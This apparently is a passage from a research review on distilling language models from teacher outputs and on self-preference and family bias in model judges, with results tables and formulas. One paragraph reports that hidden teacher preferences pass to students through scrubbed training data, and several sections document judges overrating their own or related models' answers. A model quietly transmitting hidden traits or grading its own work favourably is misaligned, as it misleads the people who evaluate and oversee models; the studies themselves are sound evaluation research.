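The fall from 20 to 15 probably overstates the loss of knowledge. Natural Questions gives credit only for an exact match with the expected answer, so a model trained to write like a chatbot may lose credit by putting a correct answer inside a paragraph. Gudibande and colleagues suspected that conversational training hurt benchmark performance. Answer format may also explain some of the narrow students' rise from 20 to 27, since the team had told ChatGPT to keep its sample answers to a few words, and 6,000 invented questions can't have covered many of the facts in the test. This fits the team's view that light fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to draw on knowledge it already has.

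The summarization results fit the thesis less neatly. The smaller LLaMA gained 6.6 points from broad imitation and 7.1 from narrow imitation, so general ChatGPT text helped almost as much as text written for the task. The conclusion is also milder in the conference version. The 2023 abstract called imitation "a false promise". The 2024 abstract acknowledges that imitation is useful for teaching models to follow instructions and avoid toxic output, though the title still contains the old phrase.

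### How closely the students copied ChatGPT's style

To measure style, the team compared the 13-billion-parameter student's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. They also sampled a second ChatGPT answer to each prompt to show how closely even a perfect copy would agree with the first.

| Measure | Raw LLaMA | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
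| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

By the end of training, the student used lists almost as predictably as ChatGPT did. It learned the confident tone within the first 20 million tokens, but its factual accuracy did not improve over that period.

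One pair of answers shows why this misleads raters. A user asks how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older algorithm for training by trial and error. ChatGPT's mostly correct answer is that actor-critic methods add a critic, which estimates how good a situation is and so makes the training signal less noisy. The imitation model's answer has the same layout, with an opening overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. But it describes REINFORCE as using a separate critic for each action, when standard REINFORCE has no critic, and the other differences it lists are also wrong. Someone who doesn't know the subject would have little reason to prefer either answer.

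The Berkeley team removed programming prompts from the human test because crowd workers could not reliably check the answers. This also removed a field in which the student models were weak.

The students also copied some of ChatGPT's caution, and produced less toxic text as the imitation data grew. Later models distilled from reasoning models have a more mixed record. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports toxic output on 20.28% of harmless prompts for distilled reasoning models, compared with 17.72% for ordinary instruction-tuned ones, and stereotyping on 10.50% compared with 4.91%. But the distilled models leaked less private information.

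### A related judge that was harder on the student

Like the crowd workers' ratings, GPT-4's stayed flat as imitation data increased and rose with the size of the base model. But GPT-4 preferred ChatGPT slightly more often than the crowd workers did.

In the Berkeley experiment, GPT-4 rated the student less generously than the crowd workers did, even though GPT-4 belongs to the teacher's family. Readers sometimes take the experiment as proof that a related judge favours a student, but such a bias should have made GPT-4 more generous than the crowd workers. GPT-4 may have caught more of the errors, or, as with Xwin-LM, a bias towards the teacher may have hidden a smaller one towards the student. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. It does show that style can mislead human raters too, so a check by non-experts would not have exposed the problem.

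*FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark from KAIST in South Korea, provides a second early result. It scores models on twelve separate skills instead of giving a single overall score. For each of 1,740 prompts, GPT-4 picks the three most relevant skills and uses a reference answer and a written scale to score each skill from 1 to 5. Two of the tested models, Vicuna-13B and WizardLM-13B, had trained on answers from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

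| Skill | Vicuna-13B | WizardLM-13B | GPT-3.5 (teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical correctness | 2.57 | 2.70 | 3.77 |
| Logical efficiency | 2.85 | 2.97 | 4.26 |
| Factuality | 3.37 | 3.38 | 3.90 |
| Completeness | 3.44 | 3.41 | 3.79 |
| Awareness of its own limits | 3.45 | 3.88 | 3.77 |
| Conciseness | 4.36 | 4.45 | 4.56 |
| Readability | 4.65 | 4.72 | 4.86 |

The students nearly matched their teacher on readability and conciseness but trailed by more than a point on logical correctness. WizardLM scored above GPT-3.5 on awareness of its limits. Ten human raters marked answers to 200 of the prompts and found a similar pattern for Vicuna and Alpaca. The raters agreed with each other fairly well on logical correctness (0.73 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance) but hardly at all on readability (0.09), one of the skills on which the students came close to their teacher.

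Ye and colleagues also tested a LLaMA-13B student with GPT-4 as both teacher and judge. The student beat Alpaca, which was trained on text from an older OpenAI model, on every skill. But it scored below GPT-3.5 on every skill, even though its teacher was better than GPT-3.5. The better teacher helped, but did not make up for the weak base model. GPT-4 may have inflated the student's scores, but not enough to match GPT-3.5's.

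When Ye and colleagues replaced GPT-4, the related judge, with Anthropic's Claude, an unrelated one, the open models trailed the commercial ones by less on logic and factuality. They suspected that Claude was too weak in those skills to detect the errors, and its scores did correlate less well with the human raters' (0.46, against 0.73 for GPT-4).

### Reasoning traces as training text

Gudibande and colleagues gave several reasons why their result might not hold elsewhere. They had collected imitation data in simple ways, and had only trained students to copy text, without using ChatGPT's feedback as a reward in reinforcement learning. ChatGPT might have seen some of the test questions during its own training, which would exaggerate the gap. They used size as a stand-in for base model quality and tested nothing larger than 13 billion parameters, though they expected imitation to work better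 with a stronger base model.

Nobody appears to have rerun the chat experiment on newer base models. The Qwen2.5-1.5B student described earlier is a partial substitute. It learned to beat its teacher on everyday prompts, while its MMLU score barely changed. This resembles the 2023 result, though the comparison is loose because the student also learned from its teacher's probabilities.

Most later experiments changed the training text instead. Reasoning models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer, and a student can train on both the trace and the answer. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 long traces from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. Its score rose from 16.7% to 56.7% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and from 48.9% to 57.0% on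 LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Both tests score correctness regardless of style, so the student had gained something that the 2023 students did not. In *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, Hu, Lu and colleagues report a notable gain in reasoning from fewer than 920 examples.

So few examples cannot contain much new mathematics. To find out what the student was learning, Li, Cao and colleagues took 4,618 correct traces from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, damaged them in various ways and trained a fresh student on each version:

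| Training traces | Average accuracy on four mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces that end in a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All reasoning steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5% |

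Differences of three or four points mean little here, since two of the four tests have only 30 and 40 problems, but the larger differences are hard to dismiss. Students learned nearly as much from traces that reached wrong answers as from correct ones, but nothing useful from traces whose steps were out of order. Copying the teacher's vocabulary was not enough. When the team deleted two thirds of the steps from the training traces, the student used reasoning words 45 times as often as the original model and wrote nine times as much, but its accuracy fell to 53.5%.

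Lippmann and Yang (2025) reached a similar result in *Style over Substance* using artificial traces that reproduced only the stylistic patterns of successful reasoning. Students trained on these traces did about as well as students trained on real ones. Performance improved even when the artificial traces led to wrong answers.

Both papers in a sense confirm the "style, not content" thesis, but "style" now covers something different. In 2023 it meant lists, length and tone, none of which helps a model get a fact right. In a reasoning trace it includes checking a step, abandoning a dead end and trying another approach. A model that copies those habits solves more problems, provided it already knows the mathematics. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 84.8% on a standard set of 500 competition problems before this training, so it already had plenty of knowledge for better habits to draw on.

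### New abilities or better use of old ones

A student can score higher because it can solve problems that were previously beyond it, or because it more reliably solves problems it could sometimes solve before. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, separate the two by giving a model many attempts at each question. If it solves a question with probability p on one attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is

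1 − (1 − p)^k

Accuracy here means the average of p, the chance that the model solves a question in one attempt, over all questions. Capability means the average chance that it solves a question at least once in a set number of attempts. With 256 attempts, a question that the model solves 1% of the time adds 92% as much to capability as one it always solves, while a question it never solves adds nothing.

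*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) applied this test to a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The student solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, so distillation did more than make its answers more reliable. The paper attributes the gain to new reasoning patterns learned from the teacher.

Kim and colleagues disagree about the cause. They compared DeepSeek's distilled model, reportedly trained on 800,000 responses, with a student they trained only on the teacher's responses to questions the base model could already solve. Both became more accurate, but only DeepSeek's model became clearly more capable. Their own student improved on easier questions and got worse on the hardest. They conclude that reasoning patterns raise accuracy, but that raising capability takes new knowledge. Their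 test is the more direct one, though the two students probably also differed in the amount and variety of their training text, so quantity could account for part of the difference.

Another of their experiments bears on the Berkeley team's prediction that imitation would work well between models with equally good base models. They used reinforcement learning to improve a copy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which raised its score on the 500 competition problems from 62.6% to 74.8%. Training the original model on only the text of the improved copy's correct answers produced nearly all of the same gain, raising its score to 74.2%. When the original model trained on its own correct answers, it reached only 63.4%.

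Work on on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores text that the student writes, also suggests that a shared origin matters. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports that a teacher's mathematical ability passed to students even when the training prompts covered only code, science or general instructions. Whether teacher and student came from the same original model mattered more than the subject of the prompts. In the 2023 Berkeley experiment, by contrast, students improved mainly on tasks that resembled their training data.

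Other studies find that much of the copying is still shallow. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared the length of models' reasoning with the time people took on the same problems. It found that teacher models wrote more on problems that people found harder, with a correlation of 0.64, but that this correlation collapsed in the distilled students. The students copied the length of their teachers' reasoning but did not adjust it to the difficulty of the problem. In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues argue that small models' gains in mathematics come more from learning the expected format than from understanding.

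Developers have also found that better-looking text does not always make better training data. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* reports that a model judge often gave a stronger model's polished solutions higher quality scores than a small model's own solutions. Yet the small model could end up worse at mathematics after training on the stronger model's solutions than after training on its own. Nathan Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that open projects have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works better.

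Sources disagree about how much distillation transfers in practice. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from an industry body of AI developers, describes distillation as passing on knowledge and capability with minimal loss. Lambert thinks it mainly gives a model a start in a new field, before extensive reinforcement learning, and that its share of the final performance is falling. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a researcher's blog post, likewise calls it an excellent way to begin training a reasoning model but far from the main driver of Chinese progress. The quantity of text has grown since the Berkeley experiment, which used about 100,000 ChatGPT outputs. Anthropic alleges that three Chinese laboratories extracted over 16 million exchanges from Claude, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* That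 may be nearer to the enormous dataset the Berkeley team thought broad imitation would need, but the number of exchanges does not show how much the student models learned.

Students can also acquire traits that no accuracy test would detect. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), researchers gave a teacher a preference, had it write solutions to school mathematics problems, then removed every mention of the preferred thing from the solutions. Students trained on these solutions still shifted towards the teacher's preference, while their mathematics scores stayed within one percentage point of a control group's. With ordinary instruction data, the effect grew by more than a third as the training set went from 1,000 to 4,000 examples. A student might similarly acquire some of its teacher's preferences about what makes a good answer,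 and a related judge may share them.

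## Do judges favour their own answers and those of related models?

A strong model may be right to prefer its own answers, because they are often better than its rivals'. Self-preference is only the part of that preference that the answers' quality doesn't explain, so measuring it requires a separate measure of quality. Researchers have tried human votes, tasks with known answers and panels of rival judges. Their results range from a large bias to none, largely because they accounted for quality in different ways.

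When a teacher grades its own student, the cause of the bias matters as much as its size. If the teacher favours text it recognises as its own, the bias counts against the student when the two are compared directly, as may have happened with Xwin-LM. But if the teacher favours familiar text, a student trained to write like the teacher could benefit too.

### Self-recognition

Zheng and colleagues looked for self-preference in their 2023 MT-Bench study by comparing the win rates that each judge and human raters gave six models. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than people gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. But the judges also favoured some other models more than people did, the differences were small and the data were limited, so they declined to say whether the bias existed. A controlled test would have required rewriting an answer in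 another model's style without changing its quality, which they had no easy way to do.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. Each model then saw one of its own summaries paired with one by another model or a person. In one test it had to pick the better summary, and in another the one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time, while Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from those written by people.

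This design can reveal a bias without human ratings. Suppose GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each summarise the same text, and both then compare the two summaries. If they judge on quality alone and agree about it, the support each gives its own summary must add up to 100%. The total was above 100% for every pair of models.

The team then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, which raised their recognition accuracy above 90%. The better a model recognised its own text, the more strongly it preferred that text, and the relationship was roughly linear. Versions fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the lengths of summaries or counting their vowels, followed the same linear relationship.

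Panickssery and colleagues caution that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference, and some of their results fit that explanation poorly. The link between recognising a given summary and preferring it did not grow stronger as recognition improved. When they labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preferences on one collection of articles, but the swap made no clear difference on the other.

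### Text that the judge finds predictable

A judge could also favour its own text without recognising it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, first measured the bias against human votes, using 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena. They defined it as the difference between two rates of agreement:

bias = P(judge picks its own answer | people preferred it) − P(judge picks the other answer | people preferred the other)

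When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time. When they preferred the other model's answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among eight judges. For three of the others the difference was negative, meaning they underrated their own answers.

This measure treats the human votes as correct, which probably exaggerates GPT-4's bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, or 88%. Some of its few losses were probably close calls or careless votes, and the measure counted it as bias whenever GPT-4 disagreed with those votes.

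To find the cause, Wataoka and colleagues calculated how predictable each answer was to the judge. The standard measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(tokenᵢ) )

Here p is the probability that the judge assigns to each of the answer's N tokens, given the text before it. A perplexity of 2 means the judge gives the actual next token a typical probability of one half, and a perplexity of 4 means one quarter. A model's own text is usually more predictable to it than other text, because the model wrote it by picking tokens to which it gave high probabilities.

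Of the six judges the team could test this way, most favoured answers with low perplexity, and four did so more strongly than the human voters. For most judges, the pattern was about the same whether or not they had written the answer. On this explanation, a judge favours its own answers because they are predictable, and would also favour equally predictable answers from any other source.

However, the team could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the largest measured bias. They tested several Llama models instead, and these also favoured predictable text more than people did.

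### Preferring one's own mistakes

On mathematics, multiple-choice and programming tasks, researchers can check whether a judge was right to prefer its own answer. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models compare their own answers with those of seven other models. They used MATH500 (the 500 competition problems mentioned earlier), MMLU, and MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks with tests. The comparisons were most informative when exactly one of the two answers was correct.

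Strong models favoured their own answers more often than weak ones did, and those answers were usually correct. When the largest Qwen model preferred its own answer on MATH500, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. But when Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and the other model was right, it preferred its own answer 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. Chen and colleagues call this harmful self-preference, and it decreased when the judge reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

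A preference for one's own wrong answers may still have little to do with whose answers they are. A judge that got a problem wrong often doesn't know how to solve it, and might fall for anybody's wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. For each question they calculated

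excess = s(judge's own wrong answer) − s(another model's wrong answer)

where s is the probability that the judge votes for the wrong answer over the same better one. If the judge is merely confused, the excess should be about zero.

The table shows results for five of the eleven judges, in percentage points. The averages in the last row come from the figures that Roytburg and colleagues published for all eleven.

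| Judge | MATH500, support for own wrong answer | MATH500, excess | MMLU, support for own wrong answer | MMLU, excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7 | 9.4 | 52.8 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1 | 20.0 | 62.0 | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.9 | −4.7 | 35.5 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.4 | −3.8 | 65.4 | 23.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 42.7 | 1.4 | 43.2 | 0.9 |
| Average of all eleven | 39.4 | 2.0 | 49.1 | 6.9 |

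On MATH500 the baseline removed nearly all of the apparent self-preference. On MMLU, seven of the eleven judges still showed a statistically significant excess over the baseline. Roytburg and colleagues found this surprising for a multiple-choice test and suggested that the judges may have responded to a persuasive style they had learned in training. Across all the experiments they repeated, the baseline accounted for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference.

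Individual judges differed widely, but some favoured their own mistakes and others disfavoured them, so they offset each other in that average. Qwen2.5-72B kept an excess of about 20 points on both tests, although its MATH500 figure is based on only 20 wrong answers. The larger Qwen models generally kept more of their self-preference than the smaller ones.

The team also repeated the news-summary experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, using GPT-5 to decide which summaries were worse. GPT-4 supported its own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less than it supported those of other models. This weakens the original finding, though GPT-5 is related to GPT-4 and may have its own preferences among the summaries.

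The baseline may also subtract too much. If the substitute answer comes from the judge's own family, a judge that favours the whole family will favour that answer too, and the subtraction will hide the bias. Whether the cause is confusion or favouritism also makes little difference to a student's score, because a judge that misses its own mistakes will miss them in a student that learned them from it.

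### Comparing judges instead of candidates

Open-ended prompts have no correct answers to check against, but researchers can have different judges compare the same answers. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, did this with four families of open-weight models from 2024: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, one judge from each family compared the answers from all six pairs of families, seeing each pair in both orders, which produced 9,312 judgments. No judge graded its own text, which separates family preference from self-preference.

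A candidate received one point when a judge picked it in both orders, none when the judge picked its rival in both, and half a point when the verdict flipped. Averaging these points gives P(j, c), the support that judge family j gives candidate family c. Awuni and colleagues split it into four parts:

P(j, c) = μ + a_j + b_c + γ_jc

- μ is the overall average.
- a_j is the judge's general generosity.
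- b_c is the candidate's strength in the eyes of the whole panel.
- γ_jc is any extra support that this judge gives this candidate.

Family preference is γ_ff, the extra support that family f's judge gives family f. By definition, the b terms sum to zero across candidates, and the γ terms sum to zero for each judge and for each candidate. Each comparison awards exactly one point in total, so no judge can give higher scores overall than another. Therefore, a_j is zero and μ is one half.

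An obvious way to look for bias is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other three. In a table with judges as rows and candidates as columns, this comparison runs along the judge's row:

P(f, f) − average of P(f, c) over the other candidates = 4/3 · (b_f + γ_ff)

The other three candidates' terms must add up to −b_f and −γ_ff, so their averages are −b_f/3 and −γ_ff/3. Subtracting these averages adds a third of b_f and γ_ff to the original terms, which gives the factor 4/3. The result still includes b_f, the family's strength, so it will make a fair judge from a strong family look biased and may hide bias in a judge from a weak family.

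The alternative is to compare the support that one candidate family receives from its own judge and from the other three judges. This comparison runs down the candidate's column:

P(f, f) − average of P(j, f) over the other judges = 4/3 · γ_ff

All four judges are grading the same answers, so b_f appears on both sides of the subtraction and cancels. The two methods give very different results from the same judgments:

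| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other three judges | Column difference | Its judge's average support for rivals | Row difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 | 48.6% | +5.6 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 | 46.0% | +16.0 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 | 48.6% | +5.7 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 | 50.1% | −0.4 |

Down the columns, which compare different judges' scores for the same family's answers, Qwen's and Yi's judges have the same bias of 7.6 points. Along the rows, which compare one judge's scores for different families, Qwen's judge looks heavily biased and Yi's looks fair. This is because the other judges also scored Qwen's answers highly, and scored Yi's much lower than Yi's own judge did. The row differences mostly show which family wrote the best answers, since they correlate at 0.95 with the families' Bradley–Terry ratings,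 which measure strength from head-to-head results. The column differences correlate with those ratings at only −0.24.

The bias averages 6.7 percentage points across the four families, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4. That is larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent entries in AlpacaEval 2.0's top ten, where the median gap is about one point.

The column comparison assumes that the other three judges are a fair standard, but a family's own judge could be right about the family's answers and the others wrong. Awuni and colleagues had people compare some of the same answers without knowing which model had written them. Adding these human verdicts to a statistical model of the judges' choices barely changed the effect of shared family (the coefficient went from 0.370 to 0.382). This makes it less likely that differences in quality explain the effect, but the check is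 weak because the two annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Leaving out Qwen's judge lowers the estimate from 6.7 to 3.7 points, and other reasonable analyses give estimates from 3.9 to 23.1. The judges also changed their verdict with the order of the answers in 55.4% of pairs. Those pairs count as ties, so they add no bias to the average. The bias is 21.1 points among pairs with a consistent verdict, but this is no better an estimate, because those pairs are a selected group in which Qwen's judge has more weight due to its more consistent verdicts.

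Awuni and colleagues also tested the predictability explanation. Judges gave tokens in their own family's answers an average log-probability of −0.69 (a perplexity of about 2), compared with −1.38 (about 4) for tokens in other families' answers. When the team added this measure to a statistical model that already accounted for quality, style and length, the same-family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained statistically significant.

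This result does not establish that predictability causes 61% of family preference. Coefficients in this kind of model can shift when researchers add a variable, even if that variable is not the cause. A third factor, such as a shared idea of clear writing, could make an answer both predictable and well rated. The team measured predictability from only the first 400 characters of each answer. They did not attempt a direct test, which would vary an answer's predictability while keeping its quality the same.

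### Judges in use in late 2026

The best evidence on current judges comes from medicine. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written each one. A judge's bias is the average rank that the other seven judges gave its answer, minus the rank it gave that answer itself, so this too compares judges on the same text.

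All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. An answer ranked one place higher is preferred to one more of the seven others, so rankings can be converted to win rates. The third column below is calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Win rate of its answers when it is the judge | Win rate under the other seven judges | Bias in places |
|---|---|---|---|
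| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 47.5% | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 62.0% | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 56.0% | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 85.5% | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 19.8% | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 47.1% | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 50.5% | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 14.2% | +0.32 |

Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked its own answers above its rivals', but the other judges usually preferred Claude's answers too. The other judges rated GPT-5.6 Sol's answers about average, yet Sol preferred them to nine in ten rival answers. A medical benchmark with Sol as its only judge would greatly overstate Sol's ability. OpenAI's models are the most common judges in medical benchmarking, according to a review cited by Ansari and colleagues.

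The team had not finished its comparison with doctors' verdicts, so any one judge might be right about its own answers. But the eight cannot all be right, because they ranked their own answers at about 3.4 on average, and the true ranks in a list of eight must average 4.5.

Judges also placed answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues warn that this average includes models ranking their own answers, so it cannot show by itself that a model favours its sibling. Together, the two averages suggest that models do favour their siblings. If models favoured only their own answers, the family figure would be about 0.6, because half of the same-family rankings come from the sibling. If every ranking counts equally, the published figures imply that judges place a sibling's answers about 1.2 places higher, and their own about 1.4 places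 higher, than judges from other families do.

The grading format also affects whether a judge appears to favour its own answers. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower out of five than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. A strict judge gives low scores to all answers, including its own. Raw scores therefore reflect the judge's generosity (a_j in the notation of Awuni and colleagues), which rankings and pairwise choices remove.

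Two other studies of recent judges also suggest that judges favour answers from their own family. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges' preferences with those of people on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. In nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related model, the judge favoured its own family's answers more often than people and unrelated judges did, most clearly when assessing overall quality and naturalness.

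*GAUGE* (2026), a study of how judges grade AI agents that carry out tasks for simulated users, had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 score the same agents. Opus scored Claude agents higher than GPT-5.5 did, and this gap was 0.75 points wider on a seven-point scale than the gap for other agents. With only two judges, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from Opus favouring Claude agents and how much from GPT-5.5 favouring the others. The two judges still ranked the agents in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.92. Family preference may therefore have little effect on rankings when agents differ widely in quality, but it could affect a claim that a student slightly outperforms its teacher, because that claim depends on a small difference.

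### Why some studies find no bias, or the opposite

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own answers while nine favoured other models' answers. They used two outside graders, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to find pairs of answers of roughly equal quality. A judge's score was how often it chose its own answer in both presentation orders, minus how often it chose a given third-party answer in similar pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −22.9 points, the strongest bias against itself. Yet in *GAUGE*, the same model, as a judge, was more generous to Claude agents, relative to GPT-5.4, than to other agents.

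The methods differ as well as the tasks. Yang and colleagues compare how a judge treats its own answers with how it treats other models' answers. This works only if the outside graders have fully matched the answers for quality, and their scores correlated at just 0.66. If the two graders overrate a model's answers, that model will appear biased against itself when it judges them correctly. Testing this would require the other 19 models to judge the same pairs.

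In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each repeatedly pick 20 story elements from the same list of 200 one-sentence descriptions, so the selections contained none of the models' own writing. The models then scored each other's selections and their own without knowing which model had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. After the team accounted for each judge's severity and each selector's quality, and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores, the average difference was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale.

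The models' selections were still distinctive enough for a simple program to identify which of the ten had made a selection about half the time, compared with 10% by chance. The judges could therefore have favoured a pattern in the selections, but did not. This fits the idea that self-preference depends largely on the wording of an answer, though choosing story elements is very different from judging a chatbot's replies.

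When Chae and colleagues labelled a selection "your own selection", it scored about 0.4 points higher than when they attributed it to another language model, regardless of who had made it. In the medical study, showing the models' names slightly reduced the average bias, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. The results may differ because "your own" is unambiguous, whereas a judge may not recognise its own name among eight product names. Hiding the names would not remove the bias, since the judges in the medical study showed it even without them.

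Explicit grading criteria would not fix this bias either. The medical judges' bias was almost the same with five criteria (1.22 places) as without any (1.26, on a sample of 100 questions).

### From the open models of 2024 to current judges

The experiment by Awuni and colleagues used judges that were about two years old by late 2026, and none was a closed commercial model. Its method applies to any judge, and studies of newer models mostly found bias in the same direction. However, the 6.7-point estimate is a poor guide to the size of the bias in other judges, because the bias of the eight current judges ranged from 0.32 to 2.94 places on identical medical questions.

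The medical average of 1.22 places equals about 17 percentage points in win rate, but this does not show that the bias has grown since 2024. The medical figure measures how models judge their own answers, not those of related models, and it comes from ranking eight answers at once. The older experiment also counted every flipped verdict as a tie, which lowered its estimate.

The predictability explanation is the hardest part to apply to the closed models that most often serve as both teacher and judge. All the direct evidence for it comes from open models, whose token probabilities researchers can obtain, so extending it to closed models is still an extrapolation.

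## Do judges favour models trained on their own outputs?

A student model trained on its teacher's answers picks up some of the features that make those answers familiar to the teacher. A judge that favours familiar text may therefore overrate its own students, even though they are separate models. Li and colleagues named this effect preference leakage in a study first posted in February 2025 and presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

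Preference leakage occurs when a judge related to the teacher gives the student higher scores than an unrelated judge of comparable ability would. The definition requires comparable ability because two judges may also disagree when one catches more mistakes.

The three teachers, GPT-4o, Gemini and LLaMA, also judged the Mistral and Qwen students trained on their answers. Students built on the same base model differ only in which teacher's answers they were trained on, so if each judge favours the student trained on its own answers, the training text is the likely reason.

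### The preference leakage score

The score compares two teachers' verdicts on the same pair of students. WR(i, j) is the win rate that judge j gives the student of teacher i, and AVG(i, j) is that student's average win rate under the two judges:

AVG(i, j) = [ WR(i, i) + WR(i, j) ] / 2

PLS(i, j) = ½ · { [ WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j) ] / AVG(i, j) + [ WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i) ] / AVG(j, i) }

Li and colleagues work through one case from AlpacaEval 2.0. The Mistral student of GPT-4o beat the Mistral student of Gemini on 55.1% of the questions when GPT-4o judged, but on only 36.8% when Gemini judged, an average of 45.95%. The Gemini student's win rates were therefore 44.9% and 63.2%, an average of 54.05%. Each judge put its own student 9.15 points above that student's average, so

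PLS = ½ · (9.15 / 45.95 + 9.15 / 54.05) = 18.4%

This benchmark has no ties, so the formula reduces to g / [4m(1 − m)], where g is the gap between the two judges' win rates for one student (18.3 points) and m is that student's average win rate. For students of similar strength, m is close to one half and the score is almost the same as g. A score of 18.4% thus means that swapping the judge changes a student's win rate by about 18 points. If both judges favour their own students equally, each adds about nine points, not 18, to its own student's win rate.

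Li and colleagues later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the original three. These are the scores for all six pairs, averaged over AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard:

| The two teachers, who also judge | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| LLaMA and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini and Claude | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 10.4% | 11.7% |
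| GPT-4o and LLaMA | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| LLaMA and Claude | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Both judges grade the same answers, so the students' quality largely cancels out, as it does in the column comparison by Awuni and colleagues. But the score measures only disagreement between the judges. If GPT-4o and LLaMA both gave GPT-4o's student 60% of the wins when an unbiased judge would give it 50%, their score would be zero. The near-zero scores therefore do not rule out bias in either judge.

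The team had three people compare the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions to check which judges were biased. Relative to the three people's majority vote, Gemini favoured its own students most, followed by GPT-4o and then LLaMA. This order is tentative because, with so few questions, chance could move a win rate by about five points.

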